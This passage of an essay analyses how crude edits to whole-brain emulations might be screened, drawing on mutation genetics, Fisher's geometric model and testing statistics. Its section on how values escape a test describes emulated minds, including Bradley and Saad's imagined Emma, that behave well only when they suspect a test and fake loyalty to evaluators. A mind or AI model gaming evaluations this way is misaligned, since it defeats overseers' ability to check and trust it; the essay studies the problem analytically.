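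This is what averaging would produce, although the study didn't test whether the mice's memories or preferences stayed the same. Spines may also turn over unusually fast in the hippocampus. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* gives a general figure of more than 5 percent of spines exchanged per day, while the review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* cites estimates for the cortex that range from 4 percent a month to 40 percent in eight days. The estimates vary partly because researchers use different methods to view the brain, and thinning the skull seems to disturb the spines less than cutting a window in it.

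Natural turnover is gentler than an editor's noise because it mostly replaces weak connections. The spines that lasted were larger than the rest, and larger spines usually mean stronger connections. Noise that multiplies every strength by a random factor changes the strong connections most.

Brains may also repair the damage. In the model described in *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning*, a memory survives as long as the connections within a group of neurons keep their total strength, even though each connection fluctuates. The neurons in the group tend to fire together spontaneously, which strengthens their connections again. An emulation without plasticity would still benefit from averaging, but it couldn't repair itself this way. If an editor added fresh noise to it every day, the errors would be about ten times as large after 100 days as after one.

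### Noise in artificial networks

Researchers have tested random changes on a large scale only in artificial networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights (connection strengths) of language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Noise improved the score on a given task more often in larger models, but changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others. Picking the best 50 of several thousand noisy copies and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard training methods. Some of the improvement was superficial. In one test on school mathematics, noise fixed the format of 19 percent of the answers and the reasoning in 12 percent. In a much smaller network that continues curves, noise produced varied continuations only if the network had been trained on several kinds of curve. When the network had been trained on straight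 lines alone, noise produced almost no variety.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy a fixed random preference for some words or word fragments over others, then selected copies and let them vote as before. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the same number of copies with noise in every weight. So the weight noise may have done little more than change which words each copy favored. Dufour and colleagues also tested the linear approximation. It correctly predicted 89.7 percent of the noise-induced changes in which word the model chose next at the usual noise level, but only 25.3 percent at six times that level.

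Noise can also damage these networks without making them differ. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used random changes to train models with billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, making 30 noisy copies at each step. At the start, noise barely changed the average score but spread the copies' scores out, so some beat their parent. Once the model was good at Sudoku, all 30 copies usually scored below it. The parent still kept improving because Dailey and colleagues updated it with an average of all 30 noise patterns, each given a positive or negative weight according to its score, instead of replacing it with the best copy. This worked better than following the best copy alone, and an editor of emulations could try it too. Each step still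 moved the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one, so these networks can absorb a great deal of random change.

None of these experiments measured values. Gan and Isola suggest that there may be "thickets of personalities" around a large model, but they didn't look for them. An emulation may not respond the same way. A language model has learned to imitate millions of writers, so a small change to its parameters may make it sound like a different one, whereas a brain has only ever produced one person's behavior. Much of the benefit also came from letting 50 copies vote, which doesn't help someone who wants a single copy with unusual values. And a brain runs continuously for years, while its activity feeds back on itself and changes its connections, so a small error has more time to grow or disappear.

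### Are brains robust to small disturbances?

Hanson's argument that emulation is possible depends on brains tolerating noise. He argued that a good enough model of the brain's small parts must exist, partly because of "the stability of brain states against small perturbations". Without that stability, every small scanning error might produce a different person.

But if he is right, noise is a poor way to make the crude modification he imagined. Suppose a scanner measures each connection strength with an independent error of 5 percent, and the emulation still has the original person's values. An editor who adds another 5 percent of independent noise raises the total error only to about 7 percent, because the variances add. That increase would probably not change the copy's values.

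One objection, from an online discussion of emulation, is that brains are robust only to problems that animals actually face, such as ageing, bleeding or having to hunt somewhere new. An emulation's operator could make many changes that no animal has ever faced, and some might affect parts of the mind that have no protection. A couple of pills or a small tumour might have changed Gandhi's mind about pacifism.

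The examples are reasonable, but neither is independent noise. A pill shifts every cell with the right receptor together, and a tumour damages one place. Hanson would probably not have disputed the examples, since he expected early emulations that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong to go mad or attempt suicide. Such an error affects much of the brain in the same direction, so it doesn't average out.

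The objection is stronger against repair than against averaging. Repair depends on mechanisms that evolved to detect particular problems, and an unfamiliar edit might not trigger them. But if a trait depends on a million numbers, averaging will largely cancel small independent errors in them, even if no animal has ever had those errors. For example, if a sodium channel naturally opens at nearly the same speed in every neuron, an editor could vary that speed slightly and at random from neuron to neuron. No brain has had to cope with that, but the effects on a trait that depends on millions of neurons should still mostly cancel. If the editor instead slowed the channel in every neuron, the effects would not cancel, and there might be no repair mechanism either.

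## What share of edits would be harmful?

An edit strong enough to change how a copy behaves may only damage it. Mutation, the blind change that evolution works with, is the best guide to how often that would happen. Among mutations with a noticeable effect, harmful ones usually outnumber helpful ones many times over, and the same is probably true of crude edits that affect a copy's ability to work. The imbalance is smaller if the edits are small or the copy is badly suited to its job. Some edits could also change what a copy wants without harming its work, and selection on values could act on those.

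### The argument from mutation

The argument for expecting harm has four steps:

1. Evolution and a lifetime of learning have tuned the brain, so its parts work together better than they would in most other arrangements.
2. A crude edit takes no account of that tuning.
3. Most changes that take no account of a system's tuning make the system work worse.
4. Most crude edits would therefore make an emulation work worse.

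Shulman also expected most alterations to impair an emulation. The weakest step in the argument is the general claim about tuned systems. It needs at least one qualification, because many blind changes to a brain, such as a little independent noise in its connections, would do almost nothing. Geneticists have measured how often blind changes to living things have no effect, do harm or help.

In 2004, Rafael Sanjuán, Andrés Moya and Santiago Elena made random single-letter changes to the genome of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, and measured how well each mutant grew. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán, 2009) describes a similar experiment on two viruses that infect bacteria. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* (2021) tracked how mutations spread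 or vanished in populations of dengue virus. *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules* examined mutations in simulated molecules that had already adapted.

| Percent of mutations | Lethal | Harmful | No clear effect | Helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 40 | 29 | 27 | 4 |
| ΦX174 (infects bacteria) | 20 | 52–57 | 23–28 | not estimated |
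| Qβ (infects bacteria) | 29 | 45–57 | 14–26 | not estimated |
| Dengue virus | 8–12 | 25–28 | roughly 60–65 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Simulated RNA | not separated | 46 | 53 | 0.6 |

Some of the differences come from the methods. The dengue figures count a mutation as harmful only if the harm was statistically clear, while the figures for the two bacterial viruses come from a fitted curve. But harmful mutations (including lethal ones) outnumbered helpful ones by about 17 to 1 in the livestock virus and by nearly 80 to 1 in the simulation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, also describes most mutations as neutral or harmful and few as helpful.

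The lethal shares are a poor guide to brains, because a virus has a tiny genome with almost no redundancy, and several of its proteins do more than one job. Cells tolerate genetic damage much better. Domingo-Calap and colleagues note that the bacterium *E. coli* can survive the loss of any one of more than 90 percent of its genes, and that inserting DNA at random slows its growth by only 3 percent on average. Brains also have a lot of redundancy, so they are probably closer to the bacterium than to the virus.

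Behaviour also gets worse as mutations build up. In a mutation-accumulation experiment, researchers split one strain into many lines and breed each line from very few animals, often just one, so that selection has little chance to remove harmful mutations. Ajie, Estes, Lynch and Phillips published such an experiment on roundworms in 2005, and Oxford University Press' textbook exercise *Mutations Degrade Worm Behavior* is based on it. They found that the worms' response to a chemical they normally avoid deteriorated as mutations accumulated. The average mutation affected this behaviour about as much as it affected reproduction.

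Tests can miss many harmful changes. In 1999, Davies, Peters and Keightley used a chemical to give worms about 200 mutations per line. Protein-coding genes differ little between related worm species, which implies that selection removes most changes to them. From this, the researchers estimated that at least 50 of the 200 mutations would be harmful in the wild. But when they measured the worms' performance in the laboratory, they estimated only about 2.5 harmful mutations per line. Either laboratory conditions were too easy to expose the rest, or their effects were too small to measure. An employer who tests edited emulations of lawyers for a week on routine contracts should likewise expect to miss much of the damage.

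### How much variation does mutation add?

Geneticists summarise the effect of one generation's mutations on a trait with two numbers. If each individual gets *U* new mutations on average, and each mutation shifts the trait by some amount *a*, then, in the terms of *Network Architecture and Mutational Sensitivity of the C. elegans Metabolome*,

mutational bias = *U* × (the average of *a*)

mutational variance = *U* × (the average of *a*²)

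The worms' deteriorating response shows bias, which pushes all lines in the same direction. Mutational variance is the variation that new mutations add. If half the mutations raise a trait and half lower it by the same amount, they add variance but no bias.

Geneticists usually compare traits by dividing mutational variance by environmental variance, the variance among genetically identical individuals. Their rule of thumb since the 1950s has been a ratio of about one in a thousand. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 in a thousand for 163 estimates from plants and animals, with 95 percent of them between 0.06 and 18 in a thousand.

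The ratio for behaviour seems to be much the same. In *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation* (2016), Huang, Lyman and colleagues split one inbred strain of fruit fly into 25 lines and bred each from ten males and ten females for 60 generations. Two lines typically differed at only 126 places in their DNA by the end, but the lines differed measurably in all five sleep and activity traits tested. For those traits and two counts of bristles, mutation added genetic variance equal to between 0.3 and 2.9 thousandths of the environmental variance per generation.

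An editor might add variation much faster than mutation does. Nobody has measured the mutational variance of a human value, but suppose it has the median ratio and half the variance among people comes from their environment. One generation of mutation would then add about 0.0011 of the total variance. If a batch of edits spreads copies of one template by 0.5 standard deviations, as turning serotonin up or down by one citalopram dose might, it adds 0.25 of the total variance. Mutation would need about 230 generations, or more than 5,000 years, to add as much.

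The comparison doesn't measure how much of the new variation is useful. Huang and colleagues found that new mutations had far larger effects than the genetic differences that persist among wild flies, and the squared effects differed by several orders of magnitude. Selection had apparently removed the mutations with large effects. The researchers could not tell whether it removed them because unusual sleep is itself bad for flies or because the same mutations did other damage.

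### Fisher's geometric model

The second kind of damage can occur because one change can affect many traits at once, which is called pleiotropy. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a simple geometric model of why pleiotropy makes large blind changes so likely to be harmful.

Suppose only two traits matter for the emulated lawyer's work, how carefully she reads and how fast she writes. Every combination of the two is a point on a map, and one point is best for her job. The template is a distance *d* from that point. An edit moves her a distance *r* in a random direction. If performance depends only on distance from the best point, the edit helps only if she lands inside the circle of radius *d* around it. *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* (2007) illustrates the model with a map like this.

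With *n* traits, the circle becomes an *n*-dimensional sphere. Let *θ* be the angle between the direction of the edit and the direction of the best point. After the edit, her squared distance from the best point is

*d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos *θ*

which is less than *d*² only if cos *θ* is greater than *r*/2*d*. When *n* is large, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the one that would help most, and cos *θ* varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The chance that the edit helps is therefore about

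1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/2*d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. The table gives this chance for 100 traits.

| Size of edit (*r*) | Template close to the best point (*d* = 1) | Further away (*d* = 2) | Far away (*d* = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 31% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 11% | 31% |
| 1 | 3 in 10 million | 0.6% | 16% |

(The approximation is too generous for the rarest cases. The exact chance in the bottom left cell is about 5 in 100 million.)

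A very small edit helps almost half the time, because the surface of the sphere is nearly flat over a short enough distance, and about half of all directions lead inside it. No edit can help a template that is at the best point. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogetically across animals* (2026) notes that in this case, if mutations affect every trait, they are all neutral or harmful.

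Fisher concluded that evolution proceeds mostly by small mutations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that small improvements are also the most easily lost. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring than average, its chance of escaping early extinction is only about 2*s*, so most mutations that raise offspring by 1 percent die out by chance. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to evolution. If the advantage is proportional to the size of the change, then with 100 traits and *d* = 1, the best compromise between the chance of helping and the chance of surviving is a size of about 0.15, where 23 percent of changes help.

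An editor can save any copy, so a good one need not be lost by chance, but the editor still has to recognize that it is good. Suppose the editor makes 100 random edits of the same size to a template at *d* = 1 and has a perfect test for finding the best. Edits of size 0.25 work best, and the best copy ends up about 3 percent closer to the best point than the template was. At size 0.5, the best of the 100 would typically be no better than the template. A noisy test could easily miss a 3 percent improvement, so the editor faces much the same trade-off as in Kimura's model, where small improvements are often lost by chance.

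In the model, edits with fewer side effects are much safer. Suppose *d* = 1 and an edit shifts each of 100 traits by 0.05, for a total size of 0.5. It has a 0.6 percent chance of helping. If it shifted only four of the traits by 0.05 each, its size would be 0.1 and its chance of helping about a third, provided the template's shortfall was spread evenly over the traits. Nobody knows how many independent traits a lawyer's work depends on, so 100 is only an illustration.

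Fisher's model also assumes that changes push equally in every direction, which real mutations may not do. Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, measured six movement behaviours, such as how readily a worm switches from crawling forward to crawling backward, in 116 lines of worms that had accumulated mutations for 250 generations. They found that mutations had clearly created variation in at least one combination of the six behaviours. The experiment was probably too small to detect every direction in which mutations had pushed the worms, but it fits the idea that blind changes alter behaviour much more in some directions than in others. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (2026) links how harmful mutations in a gene are to the gene's complexity, so edits to the most highly connected parts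 of a brain might be the most likely to do harm.

The steepness of the decline matters when an editor makes several edits to the same copy. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* (2024) describes how performance can fall gradually with distance or can resemble a table, with a flat top and a steep drop at the edge. Suppose the logarithm of performance falls in proportion to the *k*th power of distance from the best point. If a template starts at that point, ten random edits move it about √10 times as far away as one edit does. The resulting drop in the logarithm is 10 times as large as for one edit if *k* is 2, and 1,000 times as large if *k* is 6. An employer who approved edits one at a time because each seemed harmless could take a copy to the edge of the table without seeing any sign of it in the earlier tests. The model circuits of the crab's stomach, which kept their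 rhythm under moderate noise and then lost it, behaved more like a table than a gentle slope.

### How edits differ from mutations

A mutation acts from conception in every cell that uses the gene, and many lethal mutations kill an embryo before it has much of a brain. An edit changes a finished brain, in a program where cells can't starve. The same change can have quite different effects at these two stages. Strongly reducing insulin-like signalling throughout a worm's life can delay its growth and reduce its fertility, but *Multigenerational downregulation of insulin/IGF‐1 signaling in adulthood improves lineage survival* (2022) reports that reducing it only from the start of adulthood improved the worms' survival, reproduction and fitness. Researchers already knew that this pathway was a promising one to turn down, so the result doesn't indicate how often a blind edit would help. It does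 show that some changes are harmful mainly because of how they affect a growing animal.

Growing up with a fault can also be an advantage, because a young brain can organise itself around the damage, as it often does in children who lose a hemisphere. Editing an adult brain therefore probably makes instant death rarer and lasting impairment more common than we would expect from the genetics. It is hard to say how the two balance out.

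Editors can also choose the size of an edit, whereas a mutation either happens or doesn't. If boosting a receptor by 20 percent makes a copy confused, an editor can try 2 percent. Smaller edits can reduce the harmful share to close to half, but they will usually affect values less too.

The largest difference may be that an emulation could end up in work and a way of life that its brain isn't tuned for. Hanson's lawyer is good at contracts, so as a contract lawyer she is probably close to her best point. Suppose an employer instead runs her without a body, has her supervise a warehouse of robots, and replaces her with a fresh copy every three days. Evolution never prepared anyone for that kind of life. In Fisher's model, an edit of size 0.5 has a 0.6 percent chance of helping when *d*, the distance from the best point, is 1, and a 31 percent chance when *d* is 5.

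Experiments support the idea that helpful changes are more common in organisms that are doing badly. Olin Silander and colleagues grew the virus ΦX174 in populations of different sizes. Lines kept at three viruses had built up harmful mutations, and about 15 percent of their new mutations were helpful. In the largest populations, which had stayed fitter, almost no new mutations were helpful. Estes and Lynch started with worms that had lost fitness through accumulated mutations (*Rapid Fitness Recovery in Mutationally Degraded Lines of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2003). On average, the worms regained all of that fitness in fewer than 80 generations, at least partly through new mutations that compensated for the old ones.

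A new environment can have a similar effect. Böndel, Samuels and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, followed 254 mutations in a single-celled alga as it evolved in flasks. They inferred that about as many of the mutations were helpful as harmful, and suggested that this was because the laboratory is a simple environment. An alga in a flask no longer needs much of what it needed in the soil, so losing some of it may be an improvement. Similarly, an emulated lawyer who only reads contracts might do better without some of the abilities that the work doesn't use.

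However, *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* cites several studies in which the mix of harmful and harmless mutations was similar even between domesticated species and their wild relatives, despite their very different lives. One explanation is that most genes do basic work that any life requires. Much of the brain probably does such work too. Whether the lawyer drafts contracts or supervises robots, she has to remember what she was doing a minute ago, so an edit that disrupts her memory is harmful in both jobs.

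If the work keeps changing, she may never get close to her best point. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that complex organisms adapt to a fixed target in smaller steps than simple ones but follow a moving target in larger steps. In a fast-changing economy, large edits might therefore be useful more often than the left-hand column of the table suggests.

### Harm to ability and change in values

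A mutation is called harmful if its carriers leave fewer offspring. An employer would call an edit harmful if it made the lawyer's work worse, whether or not it changed her values. An edit can worsen her work, change her values, do both, or do neither.

Gentle independent noise in her connections would probably leave her as competent and as fond of leisure as before. Such an edit does no harm, but it also creates no differences for selection to act on.

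An edit may harm an emulated lawyer's ability without changing her values. If she lost much of her language, she could no longer draft a contract, though she might care as much as ever about her clients and her free time. Her employer would discard this copy, and the population's values would stay the same.

An edit may both change an emulation's values and make it worse at its work, as when many lobotomy patients lost initiative along with much of their concern for others. Such an edit creates a difference in values, but that difference can't spread unless the employer likes the new values enough to accept the worse work.

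An edit may instead change her values without reducing her ability. The patients with ventromedial damage who kept normal IQs but felt little guilt are a rough human example, at least for work that doesn't require guilt. Such edits create variation that selection can act on, because copies with the new values can compete with everyone else.

It would be a mistake to estimate the usable share by multiplying the share of edits that spare ability by the share that change values. Suppose an editor makes 1,000 edits, of which 600 spare the lawyer's ability and 100 change her values. If the two were unrelated, 60 edits would do both. But many edits spare her ability because they do nothing at all. If 500 of the 600 are like that, all 100 changes in values must be among the other 500 edits, of which only 100 spare her ability. If the changes in values are spread evenly among those 500, only 20 of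 the original 1,000 edits are usable. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has made such a count in any brain.)

If edits affect all traits equally, Fisher's model implies that any edit big enough to change the lawyer's values much would almost certainly ruin her as a lawyer. If we add one value, such as her concern for her own comfort, to the 100 traits that her work depends on, an edit of size *r* typically shifts any one trait by about *r*/10. An edit would therefore need a size of about 5 to typically shift the value by 0.5. Such an edit would move a template at *d* = 1 to a distance of about 5 from the best point for her work.

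Citalopram is a good reason to doubt that brains work like this, since volunteers who took it cared more about avoiding pain but could still weigh up their choices. Evidently some changes to the brain affect a value much more than they affect general competence. But drug companies look for compounds that affect mood without making patients incapable of work, and they discard many others, so citalopram is far from a random chemical. The typical edit to a neuromodulator setting would probably do more damage for each unit of change in values.

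The employer would also want values to move in a particular direction. Nothing has tuned the lawyer's love of leisure to suit her employer, so an edit that changes it could increase or decrease it. If both were equally likely, about half of such changes would suit the employer. They probably aren't, because brain damage removes restraint or drive more often than it adds anything. An employer who wanted less guilt would probably find a suitable edit sooner than one who wanted more enthusiasm.

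Finally, the harmful share depends on what the employer tests. A wild fly has to feed, mate, sleep and escape from predators, so a mutation that changes its behaviour a lot can hurt it in many ways. A copy that only drafts contracts has to pass only the tests that matter for that work, so a smaller share of edits will count as harmful.

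## How fast could trial and error find useful edits?

With enough computers, an editor could screen 10,000 crude edits in a week or two of the copies' time, if that is long enough to show what the editor wants to know. A week may be enough to judge how well a copy drafts contracts, but it is much less likely to be enough to judge its values, because the copy may hide what it wants, may never face a situation that reveals it, or may change only after years. Moral objections could slow the search more than testing does, since almost all the copies the search produces are failures.

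### Shulman's procedure

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman first describes this kind of search as a way to improve teaching. Operators would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, give them different lessons, and test them all. They would build the next template from the copies that did best and delete the rest to free up computing hardware. He then extends the idea to software changes that imitate drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. Because he expects most of these to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, he thinks the search is feasible only if operators can delete the failures.

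Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, raises a problem with relying on a single template. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Merging is less of a problem for crude edits than for experience, because an edit is a list of changes to settings, and an editor can apply two successful edits to the same template.

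Hanson also expects that making emulations more loyal would worsen something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. That is plausible for loyalty to a small group of colleagues. But human minds have not evolved for loyalty to a firm staffed by a million copies of oneself, so edits may still be able to increase that kind of loyalty with little loss elsewhere.

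People who discuss emulation online disagree about whether blind search would find useful edits. Some say brains are too fragile. Others reply that people can function with half a brain missing and that electrical stimulation can improve performance on some narrow tasks. The stimulation is better evidence that edits could help, since surviving the loss of a hemisphere shows only that a brain can tolerate change. Even the optimists expect the average change to do harm, but a search can still succeed if a few edits help and the editor can run enough trials to find them.

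### What a test costs

An edited copy's score will vary from run to run, and so will the template's. Let *δ* be the difference between their average scores, measured in standard deviations of that run-to-run variation. Suppose the editor wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a helpful edit and will let through 2.5 percent of edits that do nothing. The number of runs needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*δ*² ≈ 16/*δ*²

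The 1.96 is there because 2.5 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average. The 0.84 is there because 80 percent of the curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the average. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

All the edits start from the same template, so the editor can measure the template once, over thousands of runs, and treat its average as known. That halves the number of runs each edit needs.

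| Effect of the edit (*δ*) | Runs in each group | Runs per edit if the template's average is known | Experience needed to test 10,000 edits, at a week per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 1,500 years |
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 | 6,100 years |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 785 | 150,000 years |

Giving both copies the same week and the same random numbers helps less than one might hope, because some of the differences an edit causes are accidental. If the edit makes the lawyer answer the phone half a second later, she may have a different conversation and then a different week. A single pair of runs would show the edit's effect in that week, which may differ from its usual effect.

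### Screening 10,000 edits

Suppose 0.6 percent of edits help, the figure that Fisher's model gave for fairly large edits to a well-suited template. Suppose also that each helpful edit raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations, which is generous. Of 10,000 edits, 60 help, and the editor finds 48 of them. If the other 9,940 have no effect on scores, about 249 of those pass by luck. Five out of six edits that pass are therefore useless. (The proportion is lower if many of the others do obvious harm, because harmful edits seldom pass.)

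Retesting solves most of this problem. If the editor runs each of the 297 remaining edits 64 more times, about 47 helpful edits and six useless ones remain. Because so few edits need retesting, this adds only 6 percent to the total computing.

Dropping weak edits early saves many more runs. Suppose half the unhelpful edits do nothing and the other half lower scores by 0.5 standard deviations. The editor could give every edited copy ten runs and drop each edit whose average is below the template's. This keeps 94 percent of the helpful edits, half of the useless ones and 6 percent of the harmful ones, or about 2,800 edits in all. Giving only these the remaining 22 runs cuts the total from 320,000 to about 162,000, and the editor loses only one or two of the 48 finds.

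The runs are independent, so an editor with 320,000 computers could do them all at once. The screen would then take a week of the copies' time, or less than two hours if the emulations ran at 100 times human speed. Early stopping needs two rounds, so it takes twice as long but uses half the computing.

The testing time is also small for anyone who expects to make many copies. Spread over a million copies of the most successful emulation, 6,100 years of testing comes to a little over two days per copy. An edit that raised output by 1 percent would make up for the whole search in about seven months.

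### Tests that nobody can hurry

A test of whether a copy will still be loyal after ten years takes about five weeks at 100 times human speed. Extra computers let the editor test more copies at once, but they can't shorten the test.

A large number of copies can replace a long test only if the risk is the same every year. If each copy has a 1 percent chance each year of turning against its employer, about ten of 1,000 copies will turn in the first year, which is enough for the editor to estimate the risk. But if resentment builds slowly and copies start to rebel in their eighth year, an editor who runs a million copies for one year will see no rebellions.

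General ability has the same problem. An editor may have to let a copy work on hard problems for months or years to find out whether an edit has made it a better scientist.

The length of the test limits the number of generations. At 100 times human speed, an editor could produce about 5,000 generations of templates in a calendar year if each test took one subjective week, but only ten if each took ten subjective years. Slower generations have some safety benefits. Unedited emulations running at the same speed would have years of their own time to watch the search and object, and the improved copies would have time to work out how to limit further changes in their values.

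An employer who replaces each copy every few days, as Shulman proposed, can skip the ten-year test unless the job requires the copies to learn.

### How values escape a test

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and tunes by trial and error. The staff often trick Emma into believing she has escaped into the real world, then give her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again.

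Whatever Emma wants, she has a good reason to behave well whenever she suspects a test. Bradley and Saad compare her to a prisoner, who can follow the rules to get out without sharing the prison's aims. Erasing her memory stops her from learning from earlier tests, but she may still notice that something is wrong with her surroundings.

Retesting can't remove this kind of false success. Suppose 50 of the editor's 10,000 edits make copies more loyal, while ten make copies better at spotting tests and willing to behave only during them. More runs will eliminate edits that passed by luck, but the ten will keep passing, so one in six of the remaining edits will produce disloyal copies. That share could rise if the editor makes the tests harder in a way the copies can recognise.

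Shulman suggests checking copies' loyalties with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. Direct observation could catch a copy faking loyalty only if the observer can distinguish real loyalty from fake in the activity of billions of neurons, which would take far more knowledge of the brain than a crude editor has. Hanson thinks that finding and removing differences in values could generally take a lot of resources, because values may not be easy to separate from the rest of a mind.

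A copy may also pass its tests honestly and still behave differently later. The lawyer may be loyal in every contract dispute the editor can think of, but nobody has seen what she does when a client offers her a bribe that would pay for a friend's rescue. In the story, Emma's values hold in ordinary circumstances but at first give way when the company subjects her to exclusion, betrayal or bereavement.

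A copy that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million copies that each faced one such situation a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. This upper bound holds only for situations like those in the tests.

Bradley and Saad imagine the company spending about 10 million years of Emma's time on this stage, in just under two calendar years, before it lets customers use her. They made up the figure, but that much time is enough for about 1,600 screens of 10,000 edits each at the rate calculated above.

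### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A good score may also have little to do with the brain being tested. The Transmitter reports that two weeks after Eon Systems announced its fly upload, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* connected the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly's body. The team left the worm network's parameters fixed and put trainable artificial networks between it and the body. They trained those networks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing what the trainer wants, until the legs moved like a real fly's.

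The fly walked. Anyone who judged the brain model by the walking would have concluded that a worm's brain can control six legs.

Brunton's team argues that all the learning happened in the artificial network that turned brain activity into movement, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. Reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but pointed out that the team had not tried such a replacement. They suggested shuffling the worm's connections or substituting a simpler system. One reviewer noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. Another asked how the team could have discovered from the results alone that the model was meaningless, if they had not already known.

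An editor of emulations would face the problem this reviewer describes. Suppose the lawyer works with an assistant program that learns to correct her drafts. After an edit, her contracts may be as good as ever because the program has learned to fix her new mistakes. The editor could test for this, as the reviewers suggest, by scrambling the edited region completely. If the contracts are still good, their quality isn't evidence that the original edit was harmless.

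### Do good edits add up?

An editor with 47 helpful edits would want to put them all into one template, but their effects would not simply add up. If they did, and each edit raised scores by 0.5 standard deviations, the edited lawyer would be 23.5 standard deviations better than the original, which is absurd.

In Fisher's model, large edits combine very badly. Take a template at a distance of 1 from the best point for her work, with 100 traits and edits of size 0.5. A typical helpful edit moves her 0.141 towards the best point and 0.48 sideways. If the sideways movements of different edits are unrelated, her squared distance from the best point after *k* edits is about

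(1 − 0.141*k*)² + 0.23*k*

One helpful edit brings her 1.6 percent closer to the best point. Two together bring her only 1.2 percent closer, and three leave her about 1 percent further away than she was before any edit. As she gets closer to the best point, the next edit has less to improve, but its side effects do just as much harm.

Small edits combine much better. One helpful edit of size 0.1 brings her only about 0.65 percent closer, but 50 of them together bring her 18 percent closer. Helpful edits are also far more common at this size, since 31 percent of edits help, but the editor needs about six times as many runs to detect each one. The extra runs are worthwhile for improving her work, but small edits are a poor way to change her values. An edit of size 0.1 typically shifts any one trait by only 0.01, and 50 edits that the editor chose for their effect on her work would shift an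 unrelated value by about 0.07.

The editor can test combinations instead of trusting a formula. The 53 edits left after the retest (47 helpful and six useless) form 1,378 pairs, and giving each pair 32 runs would take about a seventh as many runs as the first screen. But they form 23,426 groups of three, which at 32 runs each would take more than twice as many runs as the first screen. A simpler method, which Shulman proposed, is to apply the best edit, make the result the new template and start again. Each screen then tests edits on top of those already made, but every step requires a new screen.

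Later steps will probably yield less. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes Hanson as expecting developers to try many ways of cutting corners in emulation software, checking that the emulation stayed sane. He thought they would easily make the software several orders of magnitude more efficient, but would soon find further gains hard to come by. His prediction is about how much computing an emulation needs, but edits follow the same pattern in Fisher's model, since fewer of them help as the template gets closer to its best point.

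Hidden damage can build up even while the scores improve. Suppose each successful edit lowers the lawyer's judgement by 0.1 standard deviations. A test with 32 runs would detect a loss that small only about 8 percent of the time, so the editor would usually accept the edit. After 20 such edits, her judgement is 2 standard deviations worse. The editor could detect the total loss in a handful of runs by comparing the latest template with the original instead of its immediate predecessor, but only if some test measures judgement.

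### The copies that fail

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), which covers both animals and people, proposes that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If that assumption is right, a screen of 10,000 edits might involve thousands of confused, frightened or demented people.

In a passage in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg argues that it would be wrong to switch off an emulation if it would be wrong to let a biological person in the same condition die. He warns that researchers could end up with many emulation "patients" who need expensive resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic hope of a cure. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that it is uncertain whether researchers could store such patients while trying to make a better version.

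This duty would make the search uneconomic. Keeping one copy from each of about 9,950 failed edits running for 50 years would take roughly 500,000 years of experience, about 80 times as much as the screen itself. If every run counted as a separate person, the total would be 16 million years. Pausing the copies would require only storage, so it matters a great deal whether an indefinite pause is better for them than death.

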